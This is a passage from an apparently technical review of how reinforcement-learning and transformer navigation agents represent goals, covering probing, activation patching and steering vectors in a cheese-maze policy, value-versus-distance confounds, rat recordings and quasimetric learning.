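Sakib and colleagues provide more direct evidence that an agent can reach goals using a signal that only tells them apart. Besides corrupting the exact distances, they replaced them with random numbers, one fixed set for each cell of the maze. A simulated four-legged robot succeeded in 31.9% of episodes with the random codes and 30.0% with the exact distances. The random codes contained no information about which cells were near each other, so the agent had to get any such information from its other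 inputs and training. The agents might still have learned the location of each code's cell and used it to compute a displacement.

The result also depends on how the network receives the goal. When Sakib and colleagues gave the networks an attention mechanism that used the robot's current state to select entries from the goal description, success rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with a learned goal description. An agent can therefore fail to benefit from distance information because its architecture makes that information hard to use.

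### Could the probes have missed the vector?

A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Suppose the goal's sideways offset is the product of two units' activities, which vary independently and symmetrically around zero. A linear probe would score an R² of zero, although multiplying the two activities recovers the offset exactly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, linear probes reconstructed the grid with only 39.1% accuracy and did worse than non-linear ones, which suggests that the model also encoded its map non-linearly.

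The results of Subedi and colleagues raise the same problem. A signal that gave the correct side 84.3% of the time would explain about 35% of the variance in the goal's sideways offset, if the teacher always turns towards the goal, the offset is evenly spread from left to right, and the student's errors don't depend on the size of the offset. That is far more than the linear probe's near-zero R². Either much of the steering depended on something else, such as obstacles, or the student's code contains the goal's side in a form that the output layers can use but a linear probe can't. The probe result therefore rules out a simple linear copy of the teacher's geometry, but not an internal signal for the goal's direction.

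Classifying units one at a time can also miss information spread across a population. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents estimate the value of each action from a weighted sum of 50 units. An agent loses one point per step, so accurate estimates must reflect how many steps remain. The guidance agent with egocentric actions may therefore have a readable distance signal even though none of its units looks like a vector unit.

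A non-linear probe on the whole population would be a better test, as long as researchers compare it with the same probe on the raw inputs. They would also need to check that the probe can decode a vector they have encoded non-linearly, because a failure to decode displacement from the agent would then be much stronger evidence that the signal is absent.

Researchers could test what the code does by swapping activity between runs. For the student robot, they could find two scenes that have different targets and furniture but place the target and any obstacles at the same positions relative to the robot. If only those positions matter to the output layers, exchanging the two codes should leave the wheel speeds unchanged. They could then exchange codes between scenes where the target is on opposite sides, which should reverse the turn. Success in both tests would show that the code carries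 the goal's direction in a form the output layers can use, regardless of the linear probe's result.

The agents in these counterexamples can all see a target or landmarks, and many have a goal that never moves. The blind PointGoal agents have neither advantage, so the counterexamples don't weaken the evidence from them.

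## A maze policy that marks where the goal is

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze. One of these networks contains a goal signal plain enough that researchers found it by eye, and they could redirect the mouse by editing it. The signal marks the cheese's position in the image, not its distance or direction from the mouse.

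### One network, two destinations

At every step, the network receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. It can move the mouse up, down, left or right, or keep it still. The network has no memory, but it has little need for one because the mouse and the cheese are always in view. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network. Version n was trained with the cheese placed at random among the n by n squares in the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied version 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Its output is a stack of grids called channels, each of which works as a map of the image.

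When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and occasionally reaches neither. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a fork where one branch led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those runs.

They then used a regression on three distances in the maze to predict the mouse's choice, and it predicted 82.4% of the outcomes. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the fork, measured either along the path or in a straight line. Straight-line distance still helped predict the choice after they controlled for path distance. An agent that only maximised its discounted reward would have no reason to care about straight-line distance, because the delay before the reward depends only on the number of steps.

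The straight-line effect is fairly weak. The path and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out the straight-line distance reduced accuracy only to 81.7%. In a regression on six distances, Mini and colleagues list the straight-line coefficient as +0.523, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that its sign never flipped. They also ran the three-distance regression on 13 versions of the network. The straight-line coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the path coefficient was negative in all 13.

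If the effect is real, the positions of the mouse and the cheese must interact somewhere in the network. But the network does not have to compute a distance, because the same pattern would appear if the cheese's influence faded as it spread across the image.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network's activity about halfway through consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at how the channels changed. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activity moved with the cheese.

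The cheese's location can unsurprisingly be read from these channels, since it is visible in the input image. Mini and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the policy uses the channels. They replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from a different maze and checked whether the most likely action at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy largely through the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

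The result was less impressive when averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. The action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. This average probably understates the effect, because in most corridors the sensible move doesn't depend on where the cheese is. But the 0.88% change is hard to explain if the channels carry only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the policy.

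### Moving the goal by hand

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55, one of these channels. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner and less well for places far from it. Because the channel normally reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese, the edit is better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of what they usually do.

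To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and computed a normalised path probability for each target square. For a direct route of n steps, this is

P = [π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the correct step a from square s. P is thus a typical probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

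These figures are per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. If the mouse took each step of a ten-step route with probability 0.647, it would complete the route without deviating only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time, though in either case it could still arrive after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they didn't find. Another possible reason is that a hand-made spike doesn't closely resemble the pattern real cheese produces.

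### A location, not a displacement

The mouse's behaviour fits a channel 55 that marks the goal's position on a map, rather than one that encodes the goal vector. The edit to the channel stayed in place while the mouse walked. If that edit had fixed a goal vector at "three right, four up", the mouse would have tried to go up and right from wherever it was, including from the target itself. A fixed mark on a map leads to the same place from every starting point, so the mouse has to go left to reach a mark on its left and turn back after overshooting.

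The patching experiment also supports this. Mini and colleagues recorded the replacement activity once, with the mouse at its starting square, and used it for every position of the mouse. Behaviour changed little when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, even though the replacement activity would have been wrong at almost every position if the channels had encoded the displacement from mouse to cheese.

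The cheese signal is therefore allocentric, since it marks the cheese's position within the image. It fails the first comparator test, which requires the output to change when the agent moves. It could still be a reference signal, like the grid-cell agent's stored goal code. But designers supplied that code, whereas the maze network learned to mark the cheese from reward alone, though the cheese was visible.

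### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also edited all 128 channels at once. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and took the difference in activity. They call this the cheese vector:

c = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese).

Subtracting c during later steps made the mouse largely ignore the cheese and head for the corner. At the forks of 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. In some mazes, but not all, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were absent.

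This is further evidence against a displacement. Suppose the halfway activity contained the goal vector g − p, where g is the cheese's position and p the mouse's, and contained nothing in its place when there was no cheese. The cheese vector, recorded at the starting square p₀, would then contain g − p₀. Subtracting it later would leave

(g − p) − (g − p₀) = p₀ − p,

which points back to the start. But the mouse doesn't turn back. A mark at a fixed place in the image cancels out wherever the mouse is. The cheese vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, as one would expect of a mark.

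Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek the cheese more. The researchers created a second vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the activity for the original maze from the activity for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

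Turner, who supervised the project, writes that he doesn't know the reason for either asymmetry. Both would make sense if the later layers respond mainly to whether a feature is present. The cheese is already in the image, so adding its vector only strengthens an existing mark, while subtracting the vector removes that mark. The original maze has no open path to the corner, so adding the path's vector introduces a new feature, while subtracting it has nothing to remove. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it must be incomplete, because the effect of the top-right vector sometimes grew as Turner increased its strength.

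The cheese vector's asymmetry would also be expected of a goal vector, because doubling a goal vector keeps its direction, while subtracting it from itself leaves no direction to follow. The stronger evidence against a goal vector is that one cheese vector, recorded at the start, works across the maze.

### Where the mouse's position comes in

A map of the cheese can't determine the right move alone, because the move also depends on where the mouse and the walls are. Each activation on the halfway grid depends on only part of the image. When the mouse and the cheese are at opposite ends of a large maze, no single activation there can reflect both, so the network must combine their positions in later layers.

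*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an undated follow-up on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to moves. Channel 121 is active when the route leads up, and channel 73 when it leads right. Their values are high only around the mouse, so by this stage the network has combined the mouse's position with other information about the maze.

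These channels don't encode the goal vector either. In one pair of mazes, changing a single wall meant that the mouse had to go right instead of up, and the total activity of channel 121 fell from 36.7 to 1.9. The mouse and the cheese were in the same places in both mazes, so the goal vector was the same, and the channel must reflect the next step of a route.

The move channels also affect behaviour. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the mouse found it in 40% of 1,000 mazes. Silencing channel 121 raised this to 52%. The experiment shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not how the network determines that it should go up.

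The policy may use a flood fill, in which a signal spreads outward from the goal, as in the breadth-first search described earlier. The mouse would then move towards where the signal came from. This suits convolutional layers, which pass information between neighbouring positions. If the signal leaked through walls, nearby cheese would attract the mouse even when the path to it was long, which could explain the straight-line effect.

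Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, saw tentative signs of a flood fill near the start of the network. It seemed to spread from the mouse rather than the goal, with activity for "mouse goes right" along one path and "mouse goes up" along another. This would also work if the network then checked which label had reached the cheese. But Trim and Grayston call the patterns fuzzy, and an early layer can only spread information a short way. The move channels around the mouse fit somewhat better with a signal arriving from the goal.

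The network's last layers could also subtract the mouse's coordinates from the cheese's, because they are fully connected and receive every position at once. This is less necessary because the move channels already favour particular actions before those layers.

Researchers could run the shift test by editing the mouse's position in the halfway activity, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese's position. They would need a large open room, because walls can change which first step is required from two places with the same displacement to the cheese. The network's tendency to head for the corner would also interfere, so the experiment would work best in a network that reliably seeks the cheese.

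### What the mouse aims for when it seeks the corner

The image shows where the cheese is, but nothing in it marks the corner, and Mini and colleagues did not report any channels that track the corner. The mouse might have a habit of going up and right, or it might head for a particular place.

A few single-maze tests by Trim and Grayston suggest that the mouse takes the layout of the maze into account rather than simply going up out of habit. Without any cheese, it went up with a probability of more than 80% in one maze. In another, where going left brought it closer to its goal and going up did not, it went left with a probability of 96%.

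Turner's transfer experiments suggest that the effect of a top-right vector depends partly on a location in the image. A vector from one large maze usually worked in others, but one from a tiny maze, three squares across, drew the mouse to the centre of a larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image with solid wall around them, so the tiny maze's top-right corner is near the centre of the image. The vector seems to have kept that location when it was transferred. This is only one example, and in another transfer the effect looked more like "go up, then right".

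However, the target can't be just one fixed point. In some mazes, the mouse settles well below the corner, and it goes to the corner more readily when the open squares extend further up. The network may favour open squares that are further up and to the right. That preference could be built into its weights, which would leave no separate reference signal to edit.

The network could succeed this way because of the mazes it was trained on. According to Turner, version 1 of the network, which was trained with the cheese always in the same corner square, never takes a detour to reach cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse became more likely to seek the cheese as the region where cheese was placed during training grew, but location still influenced its behavior until the region was quite large.

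Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training mazes distinguish the cheese from the corner, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. They propose choosing training mazes that maximise regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. Regret is high in mazes where the mouse misses the cheese, so training concentrates on them. In their experiments, this made corner-seeking less likely but did not always prevent it.

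The order of learning may matter too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers a self-described wild guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese, and never fully lost the first goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* similarly found that maze agents rewarded first for reaching one kind of object and then another continued to favour features of the first object, such as its shape, even when the second object lacked them. Those goals were visible objects, so the result only indirectly supports a lingering attraction to a place.

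### Goal signals in two other games

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a related maze game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, then a gem. A search for channels devoted to each object, like the cheese channels, found that the same channels responded to all four, with a strength that varied by object.

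The activity still depended on location. It was strongly negative in regions the agent had yet to visit and rose towards zero once the agent had collected the object there. When the researcher set the activity in three arms of a cross-shaped maze to zero, the agent went to the fourth. It avoided the zeroed arms even after the objects had swapped places, so the activity marked regions of the image rather than particular objects. As in the cheese network, the researcher could redirect the agent without giving it a displacement.

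Linear probes suggest a similar order of processing. They identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy in the convolutional layers, while accuracy for the direction to move peaked later, at 67.3%. These scores are only a rough guide, because accuracy for direction fell to chance in the final layer, even though the agent's moves come from that layer and it plays almost perfectly.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a mostly negative result from Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, and adding the probes' directions to the activations did not change what the agent pursued. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as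 hunting cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of their 5 million weights into the original, which then performed these tasks as well as the retrained copies. The agent's goals may therefore be learned responses to particular situations rather than a separate target that an edit could move.

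## Remaining distance as a by-product of learned value

A probe that appears to decode distance may be decoding the agent's value estimate instead, because reward usually comes sooner when the goal is closer. The reward and the discount determine how closely value and distance are linked.

### From value to distance

Suppose the agent's only reward is 1, for the move that reaches the goal, and it has to make d other moves before that one. Each of them multiplies the value of the reward by γ, so an accurate value estimate and its inverse are

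V = γ^d, d = ln V / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, distances of 10, 50 and 100 moves give values of 0.904, 0.605 and 0.366. A linear probe can't take the logarithm needed to recover d exactly from V, but the relationship is close to linear over this range. If d is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the correlation between V and d is −0.99. Banino and colleagues scored their distance probe by correlation, so a probe that only rescaled an accurate value estimate could have scored close to the maximum.

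Value depends on how long the agent will take to reach the goal, including time spent turning. If turning around takes 18 moves, an agent facing away from a goal 10 forward moves behind it has the same value as an agent facing a goal 28 forward moves ahead. In an open arena, travel time still rises with straight-line distance.

The grid-cell agent doesn't stop after one reward. It receives R = 10 points at the goal, lands at a random spot and sets off again. If W is the average value just after a relocation, then

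V(d) = γ^d · (R + γW).

Writing m for the average of γ^d over the starting spots gives W = m(R + γW), and so

V(d) = γ^d · R / (1 − γm).

The second factor is the same at every distance, so value still falls by 1% with each extra move. Banino and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and repeated each chosen action four times. Their agent reached the goal about 29 times in 5,400 simulator steps, or about once every 47 decisions. If every journey took 50 decisions, the value would be 22.6 at ten decisions from the goal, 15.1 at 50 and 9.1 at 100, ignoring the end of the episode.

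### Rewards that make value rise with distance

PointGoal agents usually earn reward for progress, which reverses the relation. Wijmans and colleagues paid their blind agents 2.5 for stopping successfully. Every other action earned the decrease in path distance, in metres, minus a penalty of 0.001. A forward move of 25 centimetres along a straight route therefore paid 0.249. With their discount of 0.99, an agent that has d such moves to make before stopping has the value

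V = 0.249 · (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) + 2.5γ^d = 24.9 − 22.4γ^d.

The table compares this with the single reward of 1 and with the scheme Sakib and colleagues used in their experiments, where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the goal. All three columns use γ = 0.99.

| Moves before the final one | Reward of 1 at the goal | Cost of 1 per move | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
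| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −9.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 0.61 | −39.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 0.37 | −63.4 | 16.7 |

Under the progress reward, value is lowest at the goal, because an agent that is far away still has more reward to collect. The same holds for the sighted agents in *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), whose reward included a penalty of 0.01 per step and a final reward of 2.5 times SPL. Partsey and colleagues used the same progress term, first with a final reward of 2.5 for success and later with the one based on SPL.

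Real agents make slower progress than this straight walk. If the blind agents get p metres closer to the goal per step on average, their value rises with distance when (p − 0.001)/0.01 is greater than 2.5, which means p must be above 2.6 centimetres. They cover about 89 metres in 1,000 steps at a path efficiency of 63%, which suggests a p of roughly 5.6 centimetres. At that pace the value would be about 5.0 at 10 metres from the goal and 5.4 at 20 metres, so it would be a poor source of information about long distances.

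The reversal doesn't rule out value as the source of a decoded distance, because a probe's weights can take either sign. But researchers could test for it by training two otherwise identical agents, one rewarded on arrival and one rewarded for progress, and comparing how their memories change with distance to the goal. The value output should rise towards the goal in the first agent and fall in the second, while there is no reason to expect a signal computed from positions to reverse in the same way.

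Raising the final reward from 2.5 to 24.9 would remove the link between value and distance, because the formula above would then give a value of 24.9 at every distance along a straight route. If a probe could still decode the distance, that information would have to come from something other than value.

### The grid-cell agent's value map

Banino and colleagues plotted the agent's value estimate across one of the larger test mazes. The estimate approximated the straight-line distance to the goal, even beyond the dimensions of the training mazes.

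This matters for the decoded distance because the value head is a single linear unit on the policy LSTM. Its output, V = w·h + b, is a weighted sum of the LSTM's activity, and so is the distance probe's. Wherever value approximates distance, the probe can therefore succeed with the value head's weights, sign reversed. Training also pushes the LSTM to make value readable, since the loss includes the value error with a weight of about 0.5. The decoding methods include no control for value.

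The baseline agent's results also fit this explanation. The grid-cell agent earned more reward than the place-cell agent, and its distance to the goal could be decoded more accurately. In the multi-room maze, the baseline agent came last on both measures, with 137 points and a correlation between decoded and true distance 0.57 below the grid-cell agent's. For an agent that seldom finds its way back to the goal, being near it does little to predict reward. But a poor navigator might equally lack a good goal vector, so the ranking fits both explanations.

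In an open arena, the goal's compass direction can't be decoded from value, because every point on a circle around the goal has nearly the same value. Value also depends on how long the agent needs to turn toward the goal, but that time depends on the angle between its heading and the goal, not on the goal's compass direction. The allocentric direction that Banino and colleagues decoded must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the two grid codes. This makes their direction result better evidence for a goal vector than their distance result.

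The value map also suggests that the network may compute distance first and derive value from it. In a maze with walls, an accurate value estimate should follow travel time along the open route. The doors in this maze change at random whenever the agent reaches the goal, which would weaken the effect of any one wall, but some effect should remain. The value estimate instead approximates straight-line distance, even in a larger maze, which suggests that the network calculates value partly from the displacement between the agent and the goal. A table of values for familiar places would not generalize as well to the larger maze. The LSTM may therefore compute a real distance to predict reward, though this would not show whether the policy uses it.

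### Tests that separate value from distance

The cleanest test is to double the reward while keeping the distance fixed. Doubling V = γ^d has the same effect on value as moving the agent closer by

ln 2 / −ln γ = 69 moves

at γ = 0.99. If a probe converts value to distance with the logarithm, its reading should drop by 69 moves, while a true distance signal should stay where it is. A linear probe would also shift, but by an amount that depends on the distance. If it was fitted to value over distances from 0 to 100, its reading would drop by about 143 moves at a distance of 10 and by 58 at a distance of 100.

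The agent needs some way to learn that the reward has doubled. The policy LSTM already receives the last reward as an input, so researchers could train the grid-cell agent on some episodes with goals worth 10 points and others with goals worth 20. The agent could then learn the goal's value from its first arrival in each episode. All later arrivals in a 20-point episode would have to be worth double too. In the earlier example with 50 decisions per journey, doubling only the next reward would raise the value by 40%, as much as being about 34 moves closer to the goal.

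Changing the discount is a less controlled test, because it requires training a new agent whose behaviour may also differ. With γ = 0.99, value falls by 0.24 between distances of 50 and 100 moves. With γ = 0.95, it falls by only 0.07, so errors in the value estimate would obscure more of the difference. Lowering γ should therefore make a distance signal less accurate for distant goals if it came from value, but not if it was computed by subtracting positions.

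Walls can help distinguish value from straight-line distance. On the walled floor described earlier, walking east to the gap shortens the remaining path but ends at the same straight-line distance from the goal as it began, so an accurate value estimate should rise along the way. But a learned estimate can stay close to straight-line distance despite walls, as the grid-cell agent's value map shows, so researchers should compare the probe with the agent's actual value output. This test also can't distinguish value from a record of path distance, such as one produced by a flood fill.

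The cheapest test needs no new training. Researchers can remove the value head's direction w from the memory state,

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] · w,

and fit a new distance probe to h′. The value head's output is now constant. A second new probe should check that value isn't still readable from other units. If distance is still decodable after value has gone, the network carries distance information that its value estimate doesn't account for. A failure would be less informative, because removing value could also destroy a real distance signal that value was based on.

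Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for value signals in a transformer that was never trained to estimate value. They trained it to predict the best action in a new environment from a record of earlier exploration, including the rewards found. They could decode value from its activity in 5 by 5 grids, but in branching tree mazes they could do so only within two or three steps of the reward. In those mazes, the network also did not choose its actions by moving toward higher-value states.

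In a small open grid, a network that represents its own position and the reward's position will contain a readable "value" even if it never learned one, so finding such a signal doesn't show that the network learned value. The transformer often took shortcuts through places missing from its record, which suggests that it had learned the grid's geometry. The contrast with the tree mazes, where straight-line geometry doesn't help, fits this reading. A distance signal can therefore arise without a value head, but that doesn't show where the signal in the grid-cell agent comes from.

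Nobody appears to have run the doubled-reward, discount or value-removal tests on an agent from which researchers have decoded distance to the goal, so the grid-cell agent's distance signal could still be value, a goal vector or both.

### The same problem in rat recordings

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. In *Distance Mapping and Variable-Specific Geometry of Goal-Relevant Frames in the Retrosplenial Cortex*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, which links several kinds of spatial information. Five rats had to find an unmarked 20-centimetre zone in a circular maze one metre across. Of 463 neurons, 62 were tuned to the straight-line distance to the goal, and most of these fired when the rat was within a ring-shaped area around it. Only 15 of the 62 encoded distance alone. The rest also encoded variables such as speed or head direction.

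The rats slowed down as they approached the goal, so a neuron tuned to speed could appear tuned to distance. To check this, Chen and colleagues simulated neurons with the recorded neurons' tuning to speed, head direction or the nearest wall, but no tuning to goal distance, and drove them with the rats' real movements. Distance was harder to decode from the simulated neurons than from the real ones, which is reasonable evidence that those variables don't fully explain the distance signal.

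The journal *eLife*'s assessment of the paper nevertheless calls the main claims about distance "incompletely supported", because self-motion and spatial signals vary so strongly with distance. One reviewer suspects that many of the neurons respond to speed, and predicts that their distance tuning would reverse if the rats had to run through the goal instead of stopping there. The reviewer also notes that the preferred distances cluster near the goal and near the wall, and proposes enlarging the arena to separate distance from boundary signals. Both experiments, like doubling the reward, would change one variable while holding the other fixed.

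The reviewers don't mention value, but it changes with distance here as well. Once a rat had waited in the goal zone for two seconds, a pellet dropped at a random place in the maze, so reaching the zone brought the next pellet closer in time. Value could explain the neurons that fire most at the goal, but neurons that prefer intermediate distances are hard to explain by value alone, since it should only rise on the way to the goal.

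The task can separate distance to the goal from expected reward. After the pellet drops, the rat leaves the goal zone to look for it, so its next reward no longer lies at the goal. A neuron that measures distance to the goal should respond the same way on this trip as on the way back, whereas a neuron that tracks expected reward should not.

### When value does the work of a distance signal

The distinction between value and a distance signal arguably matters less than it seems, because value and travel distance determine each other as long as the reward and discount stay fixed. An agent that brakes when its value estimate is high will brake near the goal, so for braking, value is its distance signal. With a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, value is exactly minus the number of moves left, and it reaches zero at the goal, as an error signal should.

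What value lacks is direction. To steer by it, an agent has to compare the values of its possible moves, as the agents of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng do. The grid-cell and PointGoal agents are built differently. In the algorithm that trains the PointGoal agents, value enters through the advantage,

A = R − V,

where R is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. A positive advantage makes the chosen action more likely in future. This is a comparison between a predicted and an actual quantity, but it corrects the policy during training and doesn't steer the agent. Once training is over, the value head could be deleted without changing a single move.

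The policy could still use the activity that feeds the value head, since both outputs share one memory. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that changing this activity changes the agent's actions. The closest experiment was done on language models, and its result is mixed.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three language models navigate 5 by 5 grids in which they could see only the four neighbouring squares. The researchers defined each move's value by the length of the shortest path remaining after it on the map revealed so far. A linear probe could rank the moves by this value, even where an obstacle forced a detour and ranking by distance while ignoring obstacles would mislead. In 34% to 58% of the situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

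Luo and colleagues then pushed the activations along the directions that the probe had read, which had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. They also compared activations for matched grids in which a square was either blocked or free, to learn how the activations change when the distances do. Adding these learned changes shifted the models' preferences more reliably, particularly in later layers.

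These models had no value head trained on the task, so the result doesn't apply directly to the grid-cell agent. But it shows that a value can be readable without guiding action.

### Learning distances on purpose

Some methods make the identity between value and distance part of the design. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) sets out the basic case. If every move costs 1, nothing is discounted and moves have predictable results, then minus the best possible value is the shortest-path distance from the present state to the goal:

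d*(s, g) = −V*(s, g).

This distance is a quasimetric, meaning it is zero from a state to itself and never longer than the route through an intermediate state. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) notes that the best route from A to B may not work from B to A, as with a ledge that an agent can drop off but not climb. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for continuous movement, in which the distance is the lowest total cost of any path to the goal.

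Quasimetric reinforcement learning trains a network to output this distance without anyone supplying it for each pair of states. States one move apart must have a distance of 1, and all other pairs should be as far apart as possible. In a row of four squares, A to D, training pushes A and D apart, but the route through B and C limits their distance to 3, so it settles there, at the length of the shortest route. If the recorded moves include a direct step from A to D, the limit drops to 1.

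Contrastive methods use recorded journeys to train a network to tell states that came later in a journey from unrelated ones. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), the later state comes after a random delay, and each extra step of delay is less likely by a factor of γ, the same decay as in V = γ^d. However, as *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, contrastive learning can recover the distances travelled by the agent that produced the recordings, but not the optimal ones. If that agent usually took 40 moves to wander between two places five moves apart, the learned distance will reflect the wandering.

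A network trained in either way contains a distance signal that depends on both the current state and the goal. Whether this signal works like a comparator's output depends on how the agent uses it. A planner that picks the move that leaves the smallest remaining distance uses the signal directly. Other systems use the learned distance only to train a separate policy network, so probing the distance network does not show what the policy computes when it acts.

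Giving the policy good distances doesn't always help. Sakib and colleagues compared goal descriptions made of exact path distances with learned approximations in nine combinations of task and algorithm. Six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact distances and one favoured the learned ones. Improving the agents' information about their own position made a much larger difference. In one large maze, at least, poor information about position had limited the agents more than the description of the goal had. Adding 256 fixed wave-like functions of the agent's coordinates to its input, which make nearby positions easier to tell apart, raised success there from 32% to 84% with one algorithm.

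## Target positions in transformers trained on mazes

Some transformers learn to solve mazes by predicting text. Like other networks trained by imitation, they have no value head that could produce a distance signal as a by-product. Their input includes the target's position, so it is unsurprising if a probe can decode it, but it is harder to determine how the transformers use it.

### A maze written as a list of connections

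In the usual format, every cell of the grid has its own token, the unit of text that a transformer reads and writes. The text begins with a list of connections in random order, each a pair of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. The start cell comes next, then the target cell, then the shortest path between them. After training, researchers supply everything except the path. The network predicts the path one cell at a time, and each predicted cell is added to the input for the next prediction.

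A transformer keeps a vector of activity for every token and updates these vectors layer by layer. At each token, attention heads give weight to certain other tokens and copy information from them. The target's token therefore stays available along the whole path, so the network doesn't have to carry the goal in a memory state as an LSTM would.

A "move" in this format is only the name of a cell, so the network can output a cell on the far side of a wall or output the target immediately.

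### Reaching the target through walls

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied two networks of this kind. The smaller has about 1.2 million parameters and learned from mazes without forks. The larger has about 9.6 million and learned from mazes with forks. (An appendix table swaps the two counts, but the layer sizes in the same table fit the order given here.) Both then solved new 6 by 6 mazes with forks and no loops:

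| Share of mazes | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Path ends at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Path never crosses a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Path is exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |

In 7 by 7 mazes, which were larger than its training had prepared it for, the larger network's paths still ended at the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of them avoided walls. The target evidently influences the output strongly, even when the network fails to follow the maze. But a high rate of reaching the target is poor evidence of navigation here, because a network that copied the target's name at the end of any path would score 100%.

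Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the larger network's activity at a single token, the marker that opens the path, to predict whether each side of each cell had a wall. The probes worked best at the second layer, where their average accuracy was above 90%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the outer walls are always present. The probes improved most during the periods of training when the network's performance rose most sharply. The smaller network had no clear linear representation of the maze.

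The networks also learned some of the grid's geometry. The cells' token vectors start out unrelated, but after training, cells that are close together have similar vectors. This relationship between distance and similarity holds only over short distances. A network could in principle subtract two of these vectors to get a rough displacement, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not probe for the direction or distance to the target.

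They did find three attention heads in the smaller network that may help it follow a path. One, which they call an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells one open step away from the current cell. Another consistently attends to the marker just after the target's name. They suggest that a later head uses this to find the target, and that the network then uses the target to choose between branches and determine when to stop. A third head attends to earlier mentions of the current cell, mainly in the part of the text that names the target. It would find a match there only once the path had reached the target, so it could also help the network stop. This evidence is correlational, because they did not silence any of the heads.

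### Adding and removing connections

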